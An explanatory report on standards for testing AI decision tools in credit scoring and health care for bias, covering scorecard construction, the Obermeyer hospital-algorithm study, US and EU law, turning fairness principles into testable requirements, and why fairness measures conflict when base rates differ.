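# Standards for Testing AI Decision Tools for Bias in Finance and Health Care

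## AI decision tools in finance and health care, and the rules that apply to them

Banks, insurers and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and which patients receive scarce care. This software, called a decision-support tool, produces a score, a ranking or a piece of advice that a person or an automatic rule uses to make a decision about someone. To build most of these tools, developers gather records of past customers or patients, choose an outcome to predict, fit a model that turns facts about a person into a score, and pick a cut-off on that score. Some of the tools are very simple by the standards of 2026. A credit scorecard, still common in consumer lending, can fit on a page, and a clerk could calculate the score by hand.

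Governments, regulators and standards bodies have written extensively about testing these tools for bias. Bias here means, roughly, a tendency to serve one group of people worse than another without good reason. A high accuracy figure does not show that a tool is unbiased. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit but turns down creditworthy minority applicants, because past discrimination shaped the records used to build it.

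The two organisations that usually matter are the provider, which builds or sells the tool, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. A bank that develops its own scorecard is both. A hospital that buys a risk score is only a deployer, and it may know little about how the score works.

### A lender predicts default

Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two credit scorecards by methods that lenders commonly use. The data came from a public set of 150,000 borrowers with ten facts about each, including monthly income, the share of available credit in use and the number of earlier late payments. Poretschkin dropped age and number of dependents on ethical grounds. The scorecards predicted default, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on a payment. Under this definition, a borrower who pays 80 days late does not count as having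 defaulted, and a lender who chose a stricter threshold would end up with a different model.

The next step cuts each fact into bands and measures how well each band separates people who repaid from people who defaulted. The usual measure is the "weight of evidence":

weight of evidence = ln (share of all repayers who fall in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in the band)

A band with more than its share of repayers gets a positive value. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then estimates how heavily each fact should count. A final scaling converts the results into whole points, so that 20 more points double the odds of repayment. In the more automated of the two scorecards, an applicant with no recent payment 30 to 59 days late gains 8 points, while an applicant with one loses 13 and an applicant with two or more loses 28. A single late payment therefore lowers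 the score by 21 points compared with a clean record, which slightly more than halves the applicant's estimated odds of repaying. Income counts for less, with a difference of 11 points between the lowest and highest bands.

The lender adds up the points and sets a cut-off, which is a business decision about how much risk to take on. Staff can still overrule the score. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a lender may manually refuse applicants with a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) even when their score is good enough.

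Bias can enter at almost any of these steps, and the remedy depends on where it enters. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates poorly also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the human ratings in his data were skewed. Suresh and Guttag sorted the sources of harm into six kinds by the stage at which each arises, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still builds on their list.

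Lending tools can be biased even when their data are accurate. If employers have underpaid one group, a tool that awards points by income band gives that group fewer points. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Removing the protected trait from the data rarely helps much. According to research reviewed in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), powerful models readily reconstruct such traits from the remaining data.

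A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends them money, so the model learns only from applicants whom earlier models or loan officers approved. This is a case of representation bias, where the data contain too few examples of some of the people the model will later score. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that testing a scorecard on accepted applicants also overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies. Suresh and Guttag call testing on the wrong population evaluation bias. Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the problem because they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random.

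Lenders don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, because they never lent to them. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, describes this problem clearly but then overlooks it. The study scores rejected applicants with the existing model, finds none in the low-risk category, and takes this as a sign that the rejections were sound.

Some people with credit files have much fuller records than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million US consumers and found that a widely used credit score predicted later default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Differences in the reports, such as few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of the gap. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it. The gap can also perpetuate itself,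 because people who cannot borrow have little chance to build a credit history.

Less visible steps also matter. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* found that a routine kind of automatic data cleaning, which discards records that look mislabelled, removed defaults at different rates in different income brackets. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a lender who sends "uncertain" cases for extra review will probably burden groups with patchy records more than others. Suresh and Guttag use the term "deployment bias" for harm that arises from how people use or interpret a finished tool.

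### A hospital predicts who needs extra care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The study had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and the later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. It covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

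The data were insurance claims from the previous year, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers had left race out. They chose total medical spending in the following year as the outcome to predict, reasoning that the sickest patients cost the most. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctors to look at further information and consider enrolment.

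The score forecast spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to poorer access to care and worse dealings with the health system, including discrimination and lower trust. A model that forecasts spending correctly will therefore understate how ill Black patients are. This is measurement bias in Suresh and Guttag's scheme, because the developers wanted to predict illness but used spending to measure it.

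Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the choice of outcome matters by training new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

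The doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. This result raises doubts about human review, a common safeguard in rules about AI, though it comes from one hospital and one programme.

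The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the predicted outcome to one that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

Medicine is also particularly prone to what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, which arises when one model is used for groups with real differences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used in diabetes care that can differ between people of different ancestry.

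### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by law. For US lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's consumer-credit rights.

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes the two main theories of discrimination in US law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A scorecard that deducted points for being a woman would be a clear example. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. The hospital's tool did not use race, and no one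 seems to have intended harm, so a complaint about it would fit disparate impact far better than disparate treatment.

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another, and it can cause two problems. A postcode can stand in for race, which lets a tool sort people by race without recording it. When medical spending stands in for illness, the tool predicts spending instead of illness.

Whether US law allows disparate-impact claims depends on the statute, and the rule for credit changed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation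 B* lists 21 July 2026 as the date the amended commentary took effect. Some other US antidiscrimination statutes allowed disparate-impact claims as of July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Principles, laws, guidance, standards and guidelines

Texts about bias in AI come from many hands, and a reader who takes them all for "rules" will go wrong quickly.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Does it bind? | How an organisation shows that it complies |
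|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | Governments, international bodies, professions, companies | No | Mostly by public commitment, since a principle sets no test |
| Law | Legislatures, and agencies with the power to make rules | Yes | Records, inspections and, in a dispute, evidence in court |
| Regulator's guidance | The agency that applies the law | Usually not in itself, but it reveals how the agency reads the law | By satisfying the agency's examiners |
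| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Only where a law or contract requires it | Its own declaration, or an outside audit or test |
| Voluntary guideline | Public agencies, industry groups, professional societies | No | Self-assessment |

Guidance deserves more attention than its modest legal status suggests. In US banking, it includes the manuals that examiners work from. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, states that a lender who refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, and that failing to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. Agencies update these manuals as the law changes. For example, the July examination procedures (CFPB, 2026) already describe the April rule.

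Whether a law covers a tool can depend on guidance. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but it applies only to systems with a "capability to infer". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on that phrase can be read to exclude logistic regression. Poretschkin understandably finds the passage confusing, since it is hard to reconcile with the Act's recitals. If the guidelines are read that way, the Act covers a scorecard whose bands an algorithm drew but may not cover one whose bands an analyst drew by hand. Poretschkin's two scorecards differ in just this way, and they rank borrowers almost equally well (0.850 and 0.852 on a common scale where 1 is perfect).

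A standards body brings experts from industry, government and universities together to agree on technical documents. The best known internationally are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work jointly on AI. They publish and sell standards but do not enforce them. Some of their documents only provide information. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), for example, is a 39-page technical report that describes sources of bias, from habits of human thought to engineering decisions, and ways to measure it. It sets no requirements, so a developer can learn from it but cannot claim to comply with it. EU law gives more weight to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

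### Certifying an organisation and testing a tool

Certificates often cause confusion because many of them cover the organisation rather than its products. A management system is the set of policies, assigned duties, records and reviews an organisation uses to run part of its work. To certify one, an outside auditor checks that it exists and that staff follow it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard for AI. In a product test, the tester runs cases through the tool itself, or checks its past scores against what later happened, and reports a number that can be compared with a limit.

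An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the maker of the hospital's tool had kept excellent records, appointed a fairness officer and checked each year that the scores predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor might have found nothing wrong. The problem would have come to light only if someone had thought to compare the scores with the patients' actual health.

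Any standard for testing these tools must therefore specify what to test, how to test it, who should test it, and what limit to apply. In the hospital's case, that means deciding whether to check the score against cost or illness, whether past records are enough or an experiment is needed, and whether the manufacturer, the hospital or an outsider with access to both should do the testing. It also means deciding whether the 7,758 excess chronic conditions that remained after the repair are few enough.

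## How an ethical principle becomes a requirement that can be tested

Most ethical guidelines for AI include fairness. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, professional societies and others. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73.

The review is now dated, and its count of 68 shows less agreement than it seems to. No catalogue of such guidelines existed, so the researchers used four web pages that listed them, Google searches for six phrases such as "AI principles", and the references in documents they had already found. They read five European languages and stopped looking in April 2019. They found no guidelines issued by an African or South American country. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags under eleven principles. "Justice and fairness"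 covered freedom from bias, but also diversity, access to AI and the right to appeal. A company that promised wide access to its products and a privacy regulator that wanted audits could both count towards the 68.

A review's findings also depend on which documents it includes. Companies wrote 19 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, more than any other kind of author, whereas *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) left out most corporate policies. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines diverged widely on what the principles meant and how to carry them out.

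### From a sentence to a test

The sentence "The lender shall treat applicants fairly" would fit in most of these guidelines, but nobody can test it as written. Suppose a lender asks its compliance officer to turn it into a testable requirement for its credit-scoring tool.

She first has to decide whom the principle protects. She takes "applicants" to mean everyone who sends in an application. A consumer advocate would add people whom the lender's advertising discouraged from applying. There is some legal support for the advocate's reading. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes a case in which the European Court of Justice ruled that a job advertisement excluding immigrants was discriminatory, without asking for proof that it had harmed anyone.

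Next she picks wrongful refusal as the harm to prevent, meaning that the lender turns away people who would have repaid, and does so more often in one ethnic group than in another. A debt adviser might worry more about loans to people who cannot repay them. Approving more applicants reduces wrongful refusals but increases the number of loans that borrowers cannot repay.

The natural measure of wrongful refusal is the share of applicants in each group who would have repaid but were rejected. The lender has no repayment records for rejected applicants, so the officer instead uses the selection ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. She can calculate it in an afternoon, but it counts justified refusals as well as the wrongful ones she set out to prevent. A colleague in the risk department would rather compare applicants with similar incomes. There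 are other measures too, and some of them conflict.

She sets the limit at a ratio of at least 0.8, a US rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Someone in the less favoured group could fairly ask why an approval rate one-fifth lower should be acceptable. The choice of what to count also affects how large a gap looks. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case that Wachter and colleagues discuss, a British rule let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Of the workforce, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women qualified, a ratio of 0.89, which is well above the limit. But 31.1 percent of women and 22.6 percent of men did not qualify, so women were 38 percent more likely to be excluded. The Court considered the difference too small to amount to indirect discrimination, the EU's rough counterpart of disparate impact.

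A fixed limit also does not account for chance. Ferrara argues that comparing a single figure with a threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Simple arithmetic supports both claims. If a tool gives every applicant a 60 percent chance of approval, a group of 20 applicants will still have an approval rate below 48 percent, four-fifths of the expected rate, about one time in eight. If two groups of 20,000 have approval rates of 60 and 49 percent, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the second group received 2,200 fewer loans and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size and show when a group is too small to support any conclusion.

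The officer also needs data, so she takes all of last year's applications from the whole country. A regional manager could object that a national average may hide a problem in one region. European courts have generally matched the statistics to the scope of the rule. The European Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule covered all of Germany, while a German court accepted Bavarian figures for a rule that applied only in Bavaria.

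The data must also show which groups each person belongs to. According to Wachter and colleagues, statistics on ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation are often unavailable in Europe, partly because privacy law discourages organisations from collecting them. A lender's privacy officer may well object to asking applicants about their ethnicity. Combinations of traits are a further problem, because a test sample can have the right proportions of each sex and each ethnic group and still misrepresent Black women (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026).

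She decides to test before launch, using past applications, and every January after that. A supervisor might prefer monthly tests, since both the applicants and the economy change. The lender's analysts would reply that one month brings too few applications from the smaller groups to calculate a reliable ratio. Courts face a similar choice between judging a rule by its effects when it was adopted and when it harmed the claimant.

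Finally, someone has to act if the tool fails. The officer requires the head of credit to suspend the tool within 30 days and look for the cause. The head of credit might want to investigate first, because suspending the tool returns the decisions to loan officers, who may be more biased than the tool. If the lender bought the tool, only the provider may be able to repair it. Rules often neglect this step. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the EU's AI Act for offering no guidance on how to improve a system that misses a required metric, and for not asking standards bodies to provide any.

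The finished requirement might read:

> Before launch and every January, the lender shall compare approval rates across ethnic groups, using all applications from the previous year. If any group's rate is below 80 percent of the highest, the head of credit shall suspend the tool within 30 days and establish the cause.

An outsider with access to the records can check whether the lender complied. But someone who endorsed the original sentence could reasonably reject this one at any of seven points.

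### What researchers measure

Researchers have proposed hundreds of measures for the officer to choose from. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 of them from 257 papers. They searched two large databases of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed up citations, and asked three experts for suggestions. At least two researchers screened each paper. The team then sorted the measures under the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified.

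Fairness accounted for 46.4 percent of the measures, transparency for 21.1 percent, privacy for 14.2 percent and trust for 10.6 percent. Together these four covered about 90 percent, after allowing for measures that fell under more than one principle. The principles researchers measure most are not always the ones that appear most often in the guidelines. Responsibility and the avoidance of harm each appeared in 60 of the 84 guidelines, but both are among the seven principles that share the remaining tenth of the measures. Trust appeared in only 28 guidelines but is one of the four most measured principles.

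For each measure, Rismani and colleagues also looked for reasoning that connects the measurement to a harm. In the lending example, the attribute is how approvals fall across groups, the measure is the selection ratio, and the criterion is the 0.8 limit. The hazard is that one group systematically gets fewer loans, and the harm is what those people lose as a result. Most measures lacked part of this chain. Only 26.9 percent came with a stated criterion, and few of the papers that stated one discussed what threshold would be appropriate. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its data, to a harm that users experienced. About 87.5 percent of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output, so most of them would not detect a problem that arises when loan officers misread a score.

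A count like this gives the same weight to a formula that every bank uses and one that nobody has used since its publication. It also doesn't show whether a measure captures the quality it is named for. The large share for fairness doesn't mean that fairness is nearly solved. Researchers may have written 367 measures because they could not agree on a few, or because approval rates and error rates are easier to put into a formula than dignity is. The search also concentrated on computing, so it would have missed much of the work in medical, legal and economics journals. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own judgement to sort the measures.

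### Rules about process and rules about results

The officer wrote an outcome requirement, which sets a limit on a measured result. She could instead have written a process requirement, which specifies what the lender must do but not what it must find: "The lender shall assess the tool for bias every year, record its methods and findings, and have a senior manager approve them."

Outcome requirements are attractive because a supervisor can compare lenders, and each lender can choose how to meet the limit. A lender also can't excuse a bad result by showing that it carried out many assessments.

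However, an organisation can meet a numerical limit in ways that help nobody. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, a ratio of 0.75. If it cuts approvals in the first group to 56 percent, the ratio rises to 0.80 and the lender passes without lending more to the second group. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* describes this kind of problem, noting that the AI Act treats a system as compliant once it meets the specification, whatever else changed. Ferrara describes another possibility, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The effects cancel out in the approval rates, but the model still treats individual applicants differently because of their group.

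An outcome requirement also does not protect people from harm that nobody thought to measure. The hospital's tool, for example, would have met a limit on errors in predicted spending.

Process requirements are better suited to this sort of ignorance. An organisation that has to ask who could suffer from a tool, and how, may find a problem that no rule-maker foresaw. Rule-makers can also adopt a process requirement before anyone has agreed on a limit, and apply the same one to a mortgage scorecard and a cancer test. The drawback is that an organisation can complete the required steps without seriously looking for problems. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites research on professional codes of ethics, which people often follow as a checklist. One meta-analysis found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation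 built it into its culture and enforced it. Codes are not the same as legally required assessments, but the finding suggests that a process requirement will achieve little without inspection.

Many rules combine the two. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", which sounds like an outcome requirement but sets no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that providers must also list the metrics they used, justify them, and report accuracy for particular groups of people. In practice, judging whether a system is accurate enough depends mostly on this documentation, because "appropriate" means little until someone gives reasons for a figure.

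An outcome requirement seems better for known harms that have a defensible measure, provided that it also guards against levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some groups worse off. Only a process requirement can cover the choice of measure and harms that nobody has identified yet.

### Can a standard settle what is fair?

Some scholars doubt that any standard can turn fairness into a fixed test. The philosophical part of the argument comes from Mittelstadt, and it runs roughly as follows:

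1. Fairness is an "essentially contested" concept. People can understand it perfectly well, argue in good faith and still disagree about what it demands.
2. The disagreement has practical consequences, because different interpretations produce different requirements.
3. Consensus on a principle does not carry over to the requirements that people derive from it. Each step, from principle to norm to technical requirement, involves a fresh decision that needs its own justification, and the justification depends on the technology, the setting and local norms.
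4. A profession with strong institutions can work through such disagreements, but AI development lacks those institutions.

Mittelstadt supports the last premise by comparing AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe duties to those patients, while companies that develop AI owe their duties mainly to shareholders. Medicine has revised its norms over centuries, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in US research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine also has ethics committees and precedents for applying principles to cases. A doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

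Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles guarantees very little. Applied to standards, this argument implies that a text everyone accepts will be too vague to test, and that making it precise enough to test will impose one contested view of fairness on people who don't share it.

The comparison with medicine is less damaging to finance and health care than to AI in general, because hospitals that use risk scores already have ethics committees and licensed doctors, and banks have examiners. The gap is mostly with software providers, which can sell a hospital a score without owing its patients anything like a doctor's duty.

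Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from EU law. To bring a claim of indirect discrimination, a person must show that a rule particularly disadvantages a protected group compared with others in a similar position. Judges decide case by case who belongs to the group, who is in a similar position, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence is enough.

Court rulings on discrimination are hard to reduce to a formula. In *Jyske Finans*, car loan borrowers born outside the EU had to supply extra identification. The Court did not accept this as ethnic discrimination, because country of birth alone does not establish ethnicity. The Swedish Labour Court, by contrast, was willing to treat a language requirement as a potential disadvantage for anyone who was not Swedish.

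The Court rarely uses numbers, and does so inconsistently. In *Moreno*, it was enough that women made up 80 percent of the people affected. In an earlier case, an adviser to the Court thought 60 percent would probably be too few. Such percentages mean little on their own, because in a workforce that is 80 percent female, a rule that affects everyone equally will also affect a group that is 80 percent female. The Court recognised this in *Seymour-Smith* and called for a comparison of the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the rule, but it has often not followed that approach.

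Wachter and colleagues regard most of this flexibility as deliberate and desirable. A software test, however, requires the group, the comparison and the threshold to be set in advance. If developers set them, they take over decisions that the law leaves to judges. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that judges, like the designers of fairness metrics, often leave their moral assumptions unstated, so developers cannot simply copy the courts' reasoning into a program.

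### What a standard could still do

Wachter and colleagues warn that without a common procedure, a would-be discriminator can pick whichever metric makes its system look best, but they do not conclude that everyone should stop measuring. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly says of the AI Act that, without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof that a system is adequate, and assessors could hardly compare these proofs.

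Their own proposal is a common baseline statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. An invented example shows how it works:

| Income band | Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | A | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| Higher | B | 200 | 160 | 40 |
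| Lower | A | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Lower | B | 800 | 320 | 480 |

Overall, the lender approves 72 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B, a selection ratio of 0.67. Group B makes up 65 percent of the refusals and 40 percent of the approvals. The disparity disappears within each income band, where group B makes up the same share of refusals as of approvals, 20 percent in the higher band and 80 percent in the lower.

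This clears the lender only if income is a fair basis for comparison. A bank would say it is, since income affects repayment. A critic would answer that comparing people within income bands hides any historical bias in pay. The statistic gives both sides the same figures but cannot settle the argument. Its inventors want only a consistent procedure for assessing evidence and would leave the interpretation to judges.

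Another reply is to accept that the choices are contested and ask organisations to defend them. A standard could require the compliance officer to record why she chose the selection ratio as her measure and 0.8 as the threshold, and which alternatives she rejected. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect European standards on accuracy to develop in roughly this way, supporting the procedure but leaving the hardest choices to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. *It's complicated* (2025) expects experts and stakeholders to refine the AI Act's non-discrimination measures while they draft standards, but notes that a standard cannot necessarily go beyond the Act. If the Act requires tests only of the data that go into a system, a standard may not be able to require tests of the system's decisions. It is also debatable whether standards bodies should make such choices at all.

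An organisation does not have to wait for a standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) responds to Mittelstadt by proposing that companies treat their own published principles as audit objectives and have internal auditors examine, before launch, how a system might fail to meet them. This gives vague principles some consequences inside the company, but the audit is not independent, because the company wrote the principles and employs the auditors.

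Requiring reasons also works only if someone competent reads them. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, neither the AI Act nor existing technical standards prescribe what form a justification should take, and outside assessors often lack the access and resources to question one. A careless inspector might accept a lender's statement that "we chose 0.8 because it is widely used" without asking how many creditworthy applicants the lender had turned away, which the lender would not know.

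## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

The selection ratio compares only approval rates, while most other measures also account for who would have repaid. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. If everyone got a loan, 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would default. These shares are the groups' base rates. A tool flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses them all. Suppose also that we know whether each applicant would default if given a loan, which no real lender knows.

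| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 60 | 120 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 80 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay, approved | 840 | 680 |

The tool catches 60 percent of the defaulters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would have defaulted. But the lender wrongly refuses 60 of the 900 creditworthy applicants in group A, or 6.7 percent, and 120 of the 800 in group B, or 15 percent. It approves 88 percent of group A and 76 percent of group B, a selection ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule.

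### What each measure compares

In the formulas below, D = 1 means an applicant would default and D = 0 means the applicant would repay. R = 1 means refusal and R = 0 means approval. G is the applicant's group and S is the score, here a predicted probability of default. P(R = 1 | G = A) is the probability of refusal in group A.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require:

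P(R = 0 | G = A) = P(R = 0 | G = B)

This measure rests on the idea that groups should share a benefit in proportion to their numbers. It appeals to people who think the difference in base rates results from injustice. If employers have underpaid group B, its members will default more often, and refusing them loans harms them again. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of crime. It is awkward to apply to lending because borrowers benefit little from loans they can't repay.

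Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require two things:

P(R = 1 | D = 0, G = A) = P(R = 1 | D = 0, G = B)

P(R = 0 | D = 1, G = A) = P(R = 0 | D = 1, G = B)

The top line compares false positive rates, the share of creditworthy people in each group whom the lender refuses. The bottom line compares false negative rates, the share of defaulters in each group whom the tool misses. This test assumes that people who behave alike deserve the same treatment. If one group's reliable borrowers get higher risk scores than another's, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*). The example tool has equal false negative rates but unequal false positive rates, so it fails this test.

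Which error matters more depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. A lender refuses them loans, so false positives harm applicants who would have repaid. When a hospital uses a risk score to decide which patients get extra care from a nurse, false negatives do the harm, because patients who need that care miss out on it.

A small error in a definition can change the result of a test. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public dashboard of fairness measures and defines equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. Those two rates always total 100 percent, so the second condition adds nothing to the first. The example tool would pass this test even though it wrongly refuses creditworthy members of group B more than twice as often as those of group A.

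Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires:

P(D = 1 | R = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | R = 1, G = B)

Each side of the condition is a positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would have defaulted. A lender that satisfies the condition has equally good grounds for its refusals in both groups. The example tool satisfies it, with a value of 50 percent in both groups. It would fail the matching test for approvals, because 4.5 percent of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 10.5 percent in group B.

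Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a cut-off:

P(D = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(D = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Calibration means that if the tool gives 100 people in either group a 30 percent risk of default, about 30 of them should default. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this counts as fairness because, without it, a loan officer has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20 percent. If the refused members of group A mostly score 25 percent and those of group B mostly score 60 percent, the people refused in group B are much more likely to default, even though every score is accurate.

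All of these measures except equal selection rates rely on the recorded outcome as the truth. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was roughly calibrated for spending but still understated how ill Black patients were.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Kleinberg and colleagues trace it to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, who wanted similar people to be treated similarly. In its usual form:

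|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ distance(x, x′)

Here f(x) is the probability that the lender refuses an applicant with characteristics x, and the distance measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan. The formula does not compare groups, so a lender could satisfy it and still approve far fewer people from group B. The distance is hard to define because someone has to decide, without guidance from the formula, whether two applicants with equal savings but different postcodes are similar.

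Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group:

P(R_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(R_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant from group B receive the same decision she would have received if she had belonged to group A. The moral idea is that nobody should fare worse because of their group. The condition is demanding because imagining her in group A also means changing whatever her group membership affected. If belonging to group B lowered her pay, the imagined applicant from group A earns more, so changing only the group on the form is not enough. To apply the measure, a tester needs a causal model of how group membership affects income, schooling and address, and cannot build one from ordinary loan records.

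### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The conflict between these measures became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal predictive value for both races. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, and that the unequal error rates followed from the equal predictive value.

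The argument takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a group of N applicants, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

1. The group contains p × N defaulters, and the tool catches (1 − FNR) × p × N of them.
2. Among the people the tool flags, the share who would have defaulted is PPV. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × p × N wrongful refusals.
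3. The group contains (1 − p) × N creditworthy applicants. Dividing the wrongful refusals by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 6.7 percent. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.6, or 15 percent. Only the base rate differs. So if a tool catches the same share of defaulters in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, it must wrongly refuse a larger share of creditworthy people in the group with the higher default rate.

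The ratio between the two false positive rates is 2.25, which is the ratio between the groups' odds of default. It doesn't depend on how good the tool is. If the lender bought a much better tool, with 90 percent of its flags correct, the false positive rates would fall to 0.7 and 1.7 percent. The gap would shrink from more than eight percentage points to less than one, but creditworthy members of group B would still be 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly refused.

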